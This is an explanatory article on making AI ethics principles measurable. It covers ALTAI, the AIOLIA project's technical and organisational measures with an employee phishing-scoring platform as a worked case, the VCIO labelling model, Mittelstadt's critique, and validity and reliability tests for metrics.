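# Practical measures for AI ethics: technical and organisational ways to make a principle measurable

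## What a practical measure is

Governments, companies and international bodies have published hundreds of guidelines on AI ethics, most of them based on much the same principles, such as transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. A practical measure turns one of these principles into something that people can build or arrange, and then check. It may be part of the AI system, such as a control that lets an operator reverse an automated decision, or part of the organisation around the system, such as a rule about which decisions a person has to make.

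Principles alone leave a lot undecided. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that an engineer can agree that fairness matters and still have no idea how to design a fair system. Someone who believes in human oversight still has to decide what form it takes, who does it and at which stage. Auditors face the same problem when they assess a system. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) argues that high-level principles are hard to evaluate, and that asking whether a system adheres to "fairness" makes sense only once somebody has translated the word into measurable indicators. Bayerl and colleagues would still keep the principles, whose loose wording lets very different industries share them. Turning ethics requirements into design measures stood out as a particular difficulty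 for practitioners in a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, cited by Prégent and Grinbaum.

One European attempt at the translation is the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ALTAI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up, presented the final version on 17 July 2020 after a pilot with over 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. It has seven sections, one for each of what the group calls requirements, which are principles under another name:

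1. Human agency and oversight: whether people supervise the system and can override it
2. Technical robustness and safety: how well it stands up to attacks, misuse and errors
3. Privacy and data governance: how the organisation handles personal data and checks the quality of its datasets
4. Transparency: whether outsiders can trace and understand what the system does
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: whether the data represent all relevant groups and the results disadvantage any of them
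6. Environmental and societal well-being: what the system does to society, to the environment and to people's skills
7. Accountability: who answers for damage, and whether an auditor can follow what happened

The group divided the requirements into smaller elements and wrote questions for them. Transparency, for example, splits into traceability, explainability and open communication about the system's limitations. One question under traceability is whether the organisation has put in place "measures to continuously assess the quality of the input data". Suppose two companies both answer yes. One runs a program that counts missing and implausible values every night and stops the system when there are too many. The other runs a program that counts the empty fields and writes the total to a file that nobody opens. Both answers are honest, but they don't reveal the difference between the companies.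 Bayerl and colleagues point out that the questions leave open what the measures should look like, which of them are sufficient, and how to judge whether they work.

ALTAI may still serve its purpose. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* presents it as a way for an organisation to see which solutions and processes it has and which it still needs. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* includes a disclaimer that the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements. The results are confidential to the user. These limits are reasonable for a tool meant to prompt reflection, but they make ALTAI little help to someone who has to decide whether a system is fit to use.

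### Technical, organisational and mixed measures

AIOLIA, a research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, set out to supply the missing detail. *Actionable guidelines for AI ethics*, the project's page in the EU research database CORDIS, describes a bottom-up method in which academics, policymakers and companies start from real uses of AI and write the guidelines together. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief "AI Ethics from Principles to Practice"* gives the project's view that many organisations struggle to apply ALTAI and the EU's AI Act consistently, and that existing assessment tools need an update. AIOLIA has an interest in this conclusion because it offers its own tools, but the question about input data supports it.

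Bayerl and colleagues define practical measures as "measurable features, dimensions or attributes related to the chosen ethical principle", and add that they must be relevant to the design or deployment of an AI model or capability. This definition excludes qualities that nobody can observe and numbers unrelated to an ethical principle, such as the size of a model file. It also excludes a company's general good conduct, unless that conduct affects how people design or deploy the AI.

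Technical measures are the tools, methods, technologies and processes that developers implement in the system itself so that it operates ethically. Bayerl and colleagues' examples include data anonymisation, techniques for explaining a model's outputs, benchmarks, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. These measures are mainly for engineers and AI developers.

Organisational measures are the structures, policies and governance through which an organisation manages its use of AI. They include ethics boards, internal AI policies, stakeholder consultation and risk frameworks, and are aimed mainly at management, training departments and human resources (HR). Bayerl and colleagues hold that an organisation needs both technical and organisational measures, so people with quite different jobs have to cooperate. The pairing resembles a phrase in EU data-protection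 law.

AIOLIA's publications differ slightly on which bodies organisational measures apply to. Prégent and Grinbaum tie them mainly to the provider, the body that develops an AI system, while Bayerl and colleagues also include the organisations that procure and deploy one. The wider reading is more useful because a deployer, the body that uses the system, often decides what an output will mean for the person it describes, and the provider may never learn of that decision.

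Some measures are both technical and organisational. Prégent and Grinbaum's Portfolio of Measures, a list for use in training, labels each of its 119 entries TECH, ORG or BOTH. One TECH entry is that people can pause, override or reverse automated decisions, and one ORG entry is a clear policy on which high-risk or sensitive decisions must involve human judgement. The example given for BOTH is entry 27, under which the organisation deals with unacceptable manipulative practices through corrective actions, design changes or restrictions on the use of the AI. Engineers make the design changes, while managers impose the restrictions. As a general rule, a safety policy together with the technical controls that enforce it counts as BOTH, and such a combination can be called a "mixed measure". All three entries serve the same ALTAI requirement, human agency and oversight, so the label depends on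 where the work happens and not on the principle, although the boundary is not always as clear as in these cases.

### Metrics and safeguards

Writers on AI ethics use the word "measure" in two senses, often without saying which they mean. It can mean finding the size of something, as in measuring a room, or acting on a problem, as in taking measures against damp. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the first sense. Its guidance on how to "measure" AI risks covers performance metrics, comparisons of a system before and after deployment, and the risks that an organisation will not measure, which it should document along with its reasons. CORDIS's *Practical ethics for the AI age*, an EU article on the results of the AIOLIA project, mostly uses the second sense. It describes the project's proposals as "safeguards", such as human oversight, appeals mechanisms, staff training and regular policy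 reviews.

AIOLIA's definition is about measurable features, which is the first sense, but most of the entries its partners supplied fit the second. They are steps taken, such as access controls, version control, mentoring schemes, review panels and written policies. Few entries are themselves measurements. Bayerl and colleagues include one called "accessibility KPIs" (key performance indicators), such as the percentage of an organisation's sites that have received at least one targeted communication about an AI system that monitors staff. Another is the analysis of a model's error rates for separate groups of employees.

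The remaining entries fit the definition only indirectly. For every entry, the partners had to state how somebody could assess whether the organisation had fulfilled it. A mentoring scheme for junior safety engineers, for example, does not measure anything, but an assessor can review its case notes and survey the staff about what they learned. This is a looser kind of measurability than the definition suggests. Such an assessment often shows that a step was taken without showing whether it did any good.

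The double meaning of "measure" can do harm. A company that reports twelve "fairness measures" may have twelve policies but no idea whether its system is fair, or twelve statistics but no plan for acting on them. Using two separate terms prevents this confusion. A metric is a defined procedure that gives a number or grade to a feature. A safeguard is an action or mechanism intended to secure a principle. A practical measure can be a metric, a safeguard, or a combination of the two.

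Decision logs are a safeguard that a metric can check. In AIOLIA's second use case, safety engineers in the car industry work with AI suggestions when they analyse hazards. The partners proposed that the tool automatically record every AI recommendation, every human validation or override, and details such as the model version, the dataset and the time. The log supports accountability because an auditor can use it to reconstruct how the team reached a safety decision. Bayerl and colleagues suggest two checks on it. The first is a yes-or-no check of whether log archives exist for all the safety analyses. The second is an audit of random samples to see whether the critical decisions have traceable justifications.

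The second check becomes a metric when someone calculates the share of sampled decisions for which the auditor can trace a justification. If the auditor samples 50 decisions and finds a justification for 47, the value is 94 per cent. The aim is for all critical decisions to be traceable, so the threshold (the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable) is 100 per cent, and the log fails the check.

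Even if all 50 decisions pass, the failure rate across the whole archive could be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). The metric also measures only traceability, so a team can score 100 per cent with justifications that are easy to find but wrong. Prégent and Grinbaum label logging TECH, but the log only stores records, so in the car-industry case quality-assurance staff and safety managers would have to do the sampling.

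### A tool that scores employees' vulnerability to phishing

AIOLIA's third use case is a good one for trying out these terms because its system evaluates people at work. A developer outside the AIOLIA consortium has built an AI platform that assesses how vulnerable employees are to phishing attacks and aims to reduce that vulnerability. It operates in several European organisations. In a phishing attack, the attacker poses as someone such as a colleague or supplier. These attacks exploit psychological biases: deference to authority, trust in the familiar, and haste when something seems urgent.

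The platform's inputs are unusually personal. According to Bayerl and colleagues, it combines data on employees' behaviour with a psychometric profile. The profile uses scales for sensitivity to threat (the Behavioural Inhibition System), sensitivity to reward (the Behavioural Activation System) and enjoyment of effortful thinking (Need for Cognition). The platform also uses contextual factors, such as how much external email a person's role brings, whether they typically use a phone or a desktop computer, and how often they have reported suspicious messages.

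The platform also runs simulated phishing attacks on staff. Training and scoring use only contextual facts that were available before the attack. What employees say afterwards, for instance that they had realised the message was suspicious, is used only for feedback and awareness. These answers reveal the outcome, so including them would make the model's accuracy look better than it is.

The platform produces a vulnerability score for each employee, a summary of the organisation's overall exposure, and recommendations for preventive action such as tailored training. The employer is the deployer, and the platform's developer is the provider. Security and HR staff use the scores, and line managers may well want to see them.

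Employees have the most at stake. Those scored too high can face needless interventions and an informal reputation as "high risk" or "untrustworthy", while those scored too low go without help against real attacks. Frontline and field workers use email less, so their scores rest on less data and may be less reliable. Bayerl and colleagues also see a danger to security, since people who feel shamed may hide their mistakes instead of reporting phishing.

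Prégent and Grinbaum wrote a fictional version of the tool, PhiShield, as an exercise for ethics reviewers. It gives employees a score from 0 to 100, with labels such as "authority responsive" and "urgency reactive". In the story, a manager excludes a senior executive assistant with twenty years of service from the executive committee because the system has flagged her for authority bias. Nobody had told her that the scores could affect committee membership, and she has no way to appeal. The sample dashboard shows a score of 90, with evidence that includes an average reply time of under three minutes to executives' emails and phrases like "Right away". The company's security department insists that the software is "working exactly as intended" and cites a 19 per cent reduction in successful phishing-test clicks. The department is answering a complaint about fairness and transparency with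 a security metric, which is an easy mistake to make in practice.

For the real platform, AIOLIA's partners proposed both technical and organisational safeguards. One technical safeguard is access control, so that only authorised functions such as security and HR see individual scores and most reports show group data. One organisational safeguard is a written policy that prohibits salary decisions and disciplinary action based on a score alone. If workflow rules in the software also block automatic disciplinary steps, the policy becomes part of a mixed measure. An auditor can check the access control against the system's logs. Checking the policy takes more effort, because the auditor has to read managers' actual decisions and look for any based on a score alone.

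## From principle to component to measure

The safeguards for the phishing platform came from a set procedure in which AIOLIA's partners divided a principle into components and wrote measures for each one. Bayerl and colleagues call this operationalisation, and they later condensed it into four steps: identify the principles, identify the components of each, create measures for each component, and validate the result. In their worked example, the principle is transparency, the component is traceability, and the measures are logging and documentation. The phishing partners wrote their entries in the same sequence, so their case can supply the detail.

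### From transparency to a log in four steps

In the first step, a team chooses the principles that matter for its system. For each one, it records a definition, the reason for the choice, supporting sources (such as a law or professional standard) and any disagreement among the people involved. The phishing partners chose transparency partly because a system that scores individual employees can look like hidden surveillance, especially if the scores might be used in performance discussions. They cited the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and recorded no disagreement.

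In the second step, the team divides the principle into components and records the same four things for each. The worked example keeps ALTAI's division of transparency, which includes traceability. The phishing partners instead divided transparency into openness about the system, access to information for all employees, and a third component that combines documentation, traceability and auditability. The third component requires up-to-date documentation and logs, with records that let an outsider reconstruct how the system produced a particular score. It is easier to tell whether an organisation has failed that requirement than whether it has failed "transparency".

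The third step takes the most work. For every measure, the team answers nine questions:

- What is the measure, in detail?
- Why is it relevant?
- How can the organisation achieve it?
- How can somebody assess whether the organisation has fulfilled it?
- What could get in the way?
- What are the risks of not fulfilling it?
- What are the benefits of fulfilling it?
- Who implements and monitors it?
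- Which laws, standards or other obligations apply?

For traceability, the worked example lists logging mechanisms, data labelling and documentation. The phishing partners wrote two technical entries. One is a "system dossier" that sets out the system's purpose, data sources, performance, limitations and version history. The other is version control for the model and its settings, with a version identifier in the logs and a change ticket for every release.

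Suppose an employee disputes a score from March, and the developer changed the model in April. The log records which version produced the score, the version registry preserves that version's settings, and the dossier describes the data it used. Without the version identifier in the log, the employer could explain only the April model, which did not produce the disputed score. An auditor would assess the version control by checking that every deployment links to a version and a change record.

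The fourth step, validation, is to look for gaps, unclear terms and inconsistencies, if possible by trying the measures in real use. In the worked example, the reviewers find that logging, labelling and documentation do not fully ensure traceability, so they also ask for organisational measures, such as a governance and oversight mechanism to guide how the organisation buys and deploys the system.

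The phishing entries show why technical measures alone are not enough. The partners added periodic internal audits that use the logs and documentation, and a named owner to keep both up to date. They warned that without the audits, documentation becomes "shelfware". They also described "shadow ownership", in which the team that built a system keeps looking after it without formally owning it. Engineers will probably notice if a log is missing, but are less likely to notice if nobody reads it.

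### The exercise of 2025–2026

The six European use cases followed an earlier, longer version of the procedure, so their results support the four-step version only indirectly. In the first cycle, from July to October 2025, the partners divided their principles and wrote measures on standard templates. In the second, from November 2025 to January 2026, CENTRIC, the research centre at Sheffield Hallam University that led the work, merged the entries into a draft for the partners to review.

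Two of the six cases are the car-safety tool and the phishing platform. In three others, doctors use AI to read chest X-rays and plan aneurysm repairs, security professionals use it to detect harmful or illegal content, and private users talk to virtual characters and personal assistants. The sixth is deepfake therapy, in which a patient talks to an AI-generated likeness of a dead relative or of the person who caused a trauma.

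Industry partners generally drafted the first list of measures because they knew the workflow. The academics then reviewed and refined it, and the two sides passed it back and forth. Most cases relied on interviews, but the car-safety partners held workshops and the deepfake-therapy partners drew on earlier studies. The plans also changed. The phishing case, for example, began as a study of AI in recruitment.

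The exercise produced 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures, of which 101 are technical and 74 organisational. Bayerl and colleagues break the measures down by principle, but two of their published row totals do not match the technical and organisational counts. The totals here are the sums of those counts.

| Principle | Technical | Organisational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-bias, fairness and non-discrimination | 14 | 10 | 24 |
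| Autonomy | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Accountability and responsibility | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Over-reliance and deskilling | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Transparency and explainability | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Robustness and reliability | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Safety of users | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Privacy, consent and data protection | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Human oversight | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Human well-being | 3 | 4 | 7 |
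| Freedom of expression and non-censorship | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **All principles** | **101** | **74** | **175** |

These numbers count entries on forms and show little else. The templates had a field for measures under every component, so principles used in several cases tended to collect more measures. The zero for human oversight is a gap in the forms, since oversight was a separate principle only in the car-safety case.

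Some entries are also repeated. The three technical measures for freedom of expression are all "building alternative narratives", listed under three different components in the content-detection case. This means writing messages for people whom violent extremists are trying to recruit, and it is not obvious why that counts as technical. The number of components is also uncertain, because Bayerl and colleagues count 37, covering 30 distinct aspects, but their case-by-case list has 57 entries.

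Four of the six cases had validation meetings, and the car-safety case had two. The content-detection and deepfake-therapy cases had none, because key staff were on leave. An outside check would have been most useful for content detection, because security practitioners could not share sensitive information and CENTRIC was itself the partner responsible for the case.

Even a full round of meetings would have shown only that the descriptions were complete and clear. Bayerl and colleagues say they cannot establish whether the measures are sufficient or effective. They offer the collection as a portfolio from which organisations can develop their own measures, and warn that an organisation that adopted every entry would still not have "solved" ethics.

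According to CORDIS, the project has since added four cases, in Canada, China, Japan and South Korea, and a tool for assessing "ethics readiness levels" that guides conversations between ethics experts and technical experts. The 175 measures come from the six European cases, although the Embassy of Good Science links them to all ten.

### The VCIO model

The German AI Ethics Impact Group had tried a different route five years earlier. VDE, an association of electrical engineers that also develops standards, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. Its *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. In this model, a value is a principle and a criterion is a component. An indicator is a question about the criterion, and its observables are the possible answers, arranged in levels. Together they make a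 metric, because they assign a grade by a fixed procedure.

*Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) sets out a branch of the model that also begins with transparency. Hillerbrand was a member of the original group. The criterion is documentation about how the AI system operates. The indicator is the question "Are the characteristics of the AI system(s) documented?", and the observables are seven possible levels of answer. For the phishing platform, an assessor would look at the system dossier. A complete and current dossier would presumably earn the best answer, an outdated one a middling answer, and a missing one the worst.

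The answers lead to a rating for each value. HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, describes a scale from A (best possible fulfilment) to G. The results would appear on an AI Ethics Label that resembles the EU's energy label for household appliances. The AI label has a row for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

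Any scheme of this kind needs a rule for combining several grades into one, and the rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose a system gets an A for documentation and a G for informing the people it affects. Averaging the two gives a D, which looks mediocre but tolerable, while taking the lowest grade gives a G. Choosing the rule is an ethical decision because it determines whether good documentation can make up for leaving people uninformed.

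Whether a system's label is good enough depends on how the system is used, so the AI Ethics Impact Group designed a risk matrix that sorts uses into five classes. The classes are based on how severe the potential harm is and how far the affected people depend on the decision. Class 0 uses need no ethical requirements, while class 4 uses should not involve an algorithmic decision system at all. For classes 1 to 3, regulators or users decide which grades to demand. An employee can hardly avoid the employer's phishing score, so the platform would rate fairly high on dependence.

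The group wanted requirements for both the system and the process around it, similar to AIOLIA's technical and organisational measures. System requirements are easier to verify and compare. Process requirements work better where values are contested, but the group feared that they invite "fig leaf behaviour", particularly from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

When it came out, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice*, a summary for the public, acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the label, the model or the matrix in practice. According to Martin and colleagues, a 2022 revision of the model covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, so it no longer includes environmental sustainability. The OECD lists the 2020 framework in its catalogue of tools, which helps people find it but doesn't show that anybody uses it.

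Martin and colleagues then extended the model to VPCIO by inserting principles between values and criteria. They added principles to prescribe how people should act, since values only describe something good, such as justice. They worked out VPCIO for two systems, a robot that explores radiological hazards and a face-swapping program, and argue that even a good blueprint needs adapting to each context. The model has had a fair amount of academic development, but this does not show that any buyer has chosen a product for its grade.

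### Starting from guidelines or from cases

VCIO works from the top down. The group derived its six values by analysing more than 100 ethics guidelines before it looked at any particular product. This makes systems comparable, so a hospital could see which of two X-ray tools has the better grade for reliability. AIOLIA's case-by-case entries offer no common scale for such a comparison.

Measures developed from a real system are less general. A question about whether somebody has documented the system's characteristics suits an X-ray tool and a phishing platform equally well, but it would not prompt anyone to put a version identifier in the log. AIOLIA's partners thought of the identifier because they started from a real system.

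Working from the bottom up has its own blind spots. In the phishing case, the platform builds psychometric profiles of employees, yet privacy is not among the three principles that its partners chose. The access control on individual scores gives employees some privacy, but the partners listed it under fairness, as a way to prevent stigma.

Nobody chose the environment in any of the six cases either, although it appears in the title of an ALTAI requirement. With a fixed list, somebody would at least have had to consider it.

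Companies also bring their own interests to the choice of measures. The virtual-assistant case lists competitor analysis as an organisational measure under autonomy. Bayerl and colleagues explain that monitoring competitors' policies can help a company assess its market position, but this does not obviously make anyone more autonomous. The phishing partners observed that data scientists tend to choose technical solutions and lawyers tend to choose governance, so the split between 101 and 74 may also partly reflect the professions of the people who filled in the forms.

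AIOLIA is less bottom-up than its publications suggest. The project selected its principles after reviewing ALTAI, the AI Act and the OECD and UNESCO guidelines, and then asked partners and outside experts which principles mattered most in each case. Because ALTAI was one of the starting points, the close match between it and the resulting principles is weak evidence that practitioners share its concerns, although Bayerl and colleagues interpret the match that way.

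The principles used in the cases did not always match ALTAI's. The two health cases relied on non-maleficence, a classic principle of medical ethics that ALTAI does not name. The content-detection case made freedom of expression a principle in its own right. The virtual-assistant partners used "safety" to mean the safety of users, while in ALTAI it refers mainly to the safety of the system.

A team could usefully combine the two approaches by starting with a framework's complete list, giving a written reason for every principle it drops, and then leaving the measures to people who know the system. In AIOLIA's first step, a team already gives reasons, but only for the principles it keeps.

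### When components overlap

In the six cases, the same component can fall under different principles, so paths such as the one from transparency to traceability to a log do not form a tree. Traceability falls under transparency in the phishing case and under human oversight in the car-safety case, whose partners also defined robustness largely in terms of traceable decisions. Auditability falls under transparency in the phishing case, but the doctors and the content-detection professionals placed it under accountability.

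A principle can also be a component of another principle. Human oversight is a principle for the safety engineers, but for the doctors it is a component of accountability. In the phishing case it helps to prevent over-reliance, and in the virtual-assistant case it is part of user safety. Transparency appears as a component of fairness, privacy and autonomy.

Bayerl and colleagues conclude that "a tidy principle-based framework is an illusion". They see principles as connected parts of ethics whose meaning shifts with the context. A little of their evidence looks like a copying error, since one overview lists components under human oversight and robustness that the medical case had listed under non-maleficence and accountability. The case-by-case list does not have this problem, and it also clearly shows that the principles overlap.

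Some of the untidiness probably comes from the method. Six teams working separately, each with its own vocabulary, will file similar things in different places. A strict editor could have merged many of them, but some overlap would remain because a log serves several principles at once. The employee needs it to understand a score, and the auditor needs it to find out who approved a decision.

The number of measures under each principle depends partly on how people classify them. In a rating scheme, an organisation might get credit for the same log twice, under transparency and under accountability. The same log can also harm another principle. The phishing partners noted that logs with too much detail raise privacy concerns, but a form that lists each measure under a single component has no obvious place to record harm to other principles.

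Bayerl and colleagues suggest that a team short of resources consider dropping principles or components whose measures largely overlap. This saves work but can lose a requirement. For example, if a team drops accountability because the transparency log seems to cover it, nobody may notice that the log doesn't record who approved the decision.

A safer solution is to record each measure once, list every component it affects, and check the measure separately for each component. For the phishing log, the transparency check would be whether an employee can get an explanation of a score. The accountability check would be whether the log names the reviewer, and the privacy check would cover who can read the log and how long the employer keeps it.

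### Mittelstadt's objection

A deeper doubt about the whole enterprise comes from Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Those principles have had real influence on medicine, so it is tempting to expect the same in AI. Mittelstadt argues that they work in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks:

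1. Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no such relationship with the people their systems affect.
2. Medicine has a long professional history, which has produced detailed norms of good practice.
3. Medicine has proven methods for translating principles into practice, such as ethics committees and the study of past cases.
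4. Doctors who break the rules face legal and professional consequences.

Without these supports, agreement on principles can be shallow. Two companies can both endorse fairness but have incompatible ideas of what it requires, and the principle alone is not enough to determine which is right. Whoever builds the system then has to choose, under whatever commercial pressure exists at the time. Stix (2021), who was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group, describes a wider debate about whether anyone was putting the principles into practice. Zhou and Chen (2022), in *AI Ethics*, also point to a lack of effective collaboration among the people involved.

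Co-creation is a partial reply, and Mittelstadt would have some sympathy with it, since the 2019 paper recommends more bottom-up work on cases. AIOLIA's procedure tries to provide the third support, a method. It has engineers and ethicists write down what a principle requires of one particular system and record where they disagree. A later team can use this record to see the choice that was made and reopen it, even after the measures are final.

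The disagreement field worked well in the medical case. Developers can explain how a model works in general, which is fairly standard practice. Clinicians need to know why the system suspects breast cancer in a particular patient's scan, which is technically harder. The industry partners argued that justifying a result from one unique image is virtually impossible. So two groups that both supported explainability wanted different things from it, as Mittelstadt would predict. A hospital can see from the record that there are two kinds of explanation, but the record doesn't establish which one it should insist on.

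The forms contain 16 definitions of the cases' principles, 12 of them with no reported disagreement. The other four include the medical entry on explainability and one from deepfake therapy, where the practitioners thought the therapist and the clinical setting mattered more than the technology.

The content-detection case reports no disagreement on any of its three principles, although it deals with hate speech and free expression, which people often disagree about. The partners may have agreed, but the blank field is poor evidence of that, because the form covered only disagreement over whether to include a principle, and this was one of the cases without a validation meeting.

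Co-creation also does little to provide Mittelstadt's other three supports. It may help build professional norms over time, but it creates no fiduciary duty and no penalties. The developer of the phishing platform could help write every measure on the list without taking on any duty to an employee whose score is wrong. That duty has to come from a law, a contract or the employer's own rules.

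## What makes a feature measurable

A law or contract can require an employer to use AI fairly, but someone then has to check whether the employer does. Some features of a system are easy to count but don't help much with this check. For example, the fields in a log can be counted exactly, but a high number doesn't make the system transparent. A useful metric needs defensible links to both the principle behind it and the people the principle protects.

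### From a system part to a harm

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) describe these links using ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. Their chain starts with a part of the AI system: the data, the model, the output, the way users interact with the output, or the full system. They call this part a "component", which is different from a component of a principle. The table shows the chain for the phishing platform, with an invented metric and threshold.

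| Link | Meaning | Phishing platform |
|---|---|---|
| System part | The place where somebody takes the measurement | The output, meaning each employee's vulnerability score |
| Attribute | An observable property of that part | How mistaken "high risk" labels fall on different groups of staff |
| Metric | A procedure that puts a number on the attribute | Among employees who resisted every simulated attack, the share with a "high risk" label, for field staff and for office staff |
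| Threshold | The value that separates acceptable from unacceptable | The share for field staff is at most 1.25 times the share for office staff |
| Hazard | A condition that makes harm possible | The platform mislabels field staff far more often |
| Harm | What people go through as a result | A field engineer loses a promotion because a manager saw the label |

A hazard does not always lead to harm. If the access control works and managers never see individual scores, field staff may suffer little from an uneven error rate. Harm can also occur without this hazard, since a manager could hold a correct score against someone. We cannot distinguish these cases with a metric on the output, because what happens to the employee depends on the organisation.

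### Reliability

Social scientists have long used metrics to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this experience to computing. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between what a system is meant to measure and the observable stand-in it uses. They use reliability and validity to find the mismatch.

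A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result when the thing being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A New York school system rated its teachers with a model based on changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly ever improves that fast, so the model was probably measuring something else.

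An employee's phishing score may jump between March and April because the employee became careless or because the developer released a new model. To find out, an assessor can run the old and new models on the March data. If the scores differ, the new model is at least part of the reason.

A test of this kind can take very little work. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn double, and so receive too little benefit. The developers could have caught the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the monthly income stayed the same.

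### Seven tests of validity

A metric can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, just as a ruler with its first centimetre missing gives the same wrong length every time. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds. Each kind suggests a test, which an assessor could apply to the phishing platform's vulnerability score as follows:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible? Show a sample to experienced security staff and ask about any that seem absurd.
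- Content validity: does the score cover everything that "vulnerable to phishing" means, and nothing else? Compare the inputs with a definition agreed beforehand. A score that uses only email behaviour would miss fraud by telephone.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with a sound measurement of the same thing? Compare it with the results of another firm's simulated attacks.
- Discriminant validity: does it follow something that it should not? Check whether the score simply rises with the amount of email that a person receives.
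- Predictive validity: does it predict related events that played no part in the score? Compare it with real incidents over the following year.
- Hypothesis validity: does it fit what researchers already know? If haste makes people easier to deceive, scores should be higher in teams that work under time pressure.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the score? Check whether employees report fewer suspicious messages once they know that the employer scores them.

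One fault can show up in several of these tests. Some American healthcare providers used models to choose patients for extra-care programmes meant for those with the greatest needs. The models predicted future costs rather than needs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more, but patients with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill. According to Jacobs and Wallach, Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, which is hard to reconcile with what is known about health in the United States (discriminant validity). Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy (predictive validity), and Black patients lost out on extra care (consequential validity). A developer who checked only how accurately the model predicted costs could have missed these problems.

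Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, can be misleading when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of these tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as reoffending.

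How to repair a failed metric depends on whether it lacks validity or reliability. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language technology, points out that a metric with poor validity may still work well for another kind of bias. If the metric has poor reliability, the theory behind it may be sound and only the proxies may need replacing.

### An invented audit

Suppose an organisation defines traceability as the share of AI-assisted decisions that an auditor can reconstruct from the logs, and sets the threshold at 95 per cent. The auditor draws 50 decisions at random and reconstructs 46, or 92 per cent.

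This is below the threshold, but it describes 50 decisions, and the organisation wants to know about the thousands in its archive. The auditor can estimate the range of plausible values for the archive with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. For a share *p* in a sample of size *n*, the ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

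At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, *z* is 1.96, and the interval runs from about 81 to 97 per cent. The threshold lies inside this interval, so we cannot tell from this sample whether the logs are good enough.

If the rate stayed at 92 per cent, the auditor would need a sample of a little over 200 decisions for the whole interval to fall below the threshold. A sample of 50 is also too small to show that the logs pass, because even with no failures, the auditor would have to reconstruct 73 decisions to lift the lower end of the interval to 95 per cent.

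The organisation therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases as well as a threshold. The logs pass if it accepts them until a sample proves them inadequate, but fail if it requires proof that they are adequate. A threshold of 100 per cent, as in the car-safety case, avoids this problem because a single failure shows that the threshold has not been met.

The interval covers only the variation that comes from random sampling. It doesn't cover differences between auditors, who rely partly on judgement to decide whether a record is good enough to "reconstruct" a decision. Jacobs and Wallach set agreement between raters aside as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it matters a great deal here. If a second auditor looks at the same 50 decisions and reconstructs only 41, the definition needs tightening before anyone draws a larger sample.

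The metric's validity is also questionable. The organisation wanted transparency, but it measured whether a trained auditor with full access to the logs can work out what happened. An employee may not have that access, or even know that a score exists. The phishing partners divided transparency into three components, and the auditor's metric covers only part of the documentation component.

A simple check would be to ask the employees concerned to explain their scores. If employees whose scores the auditor could reconstruct understand their scores no better than the others do, the organisation has measured something useful for accountability and should report it as accountability.

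### Measuring generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to measure because there is often no agreed right answer to compare an output with. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators work on four levels. The "background concept" is everything people might mean by a word. The "systematized concept" is an explicit definition that ties the word to observable signs. The instruments, such as human annotators or scoring rules, detect those signs, and the measurements are the results.

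To measure how much a system's outputs demean social groups, an evaluator first chooses the groups and lists demeaning patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Annotators then count the patterns in each output, and the evaluator adds up the counts. People with disabilities might object that the list omits a pattern they know well, in which others call them "inspirational", and this would be a fault in the definition. A bug that leaves a listed pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument.

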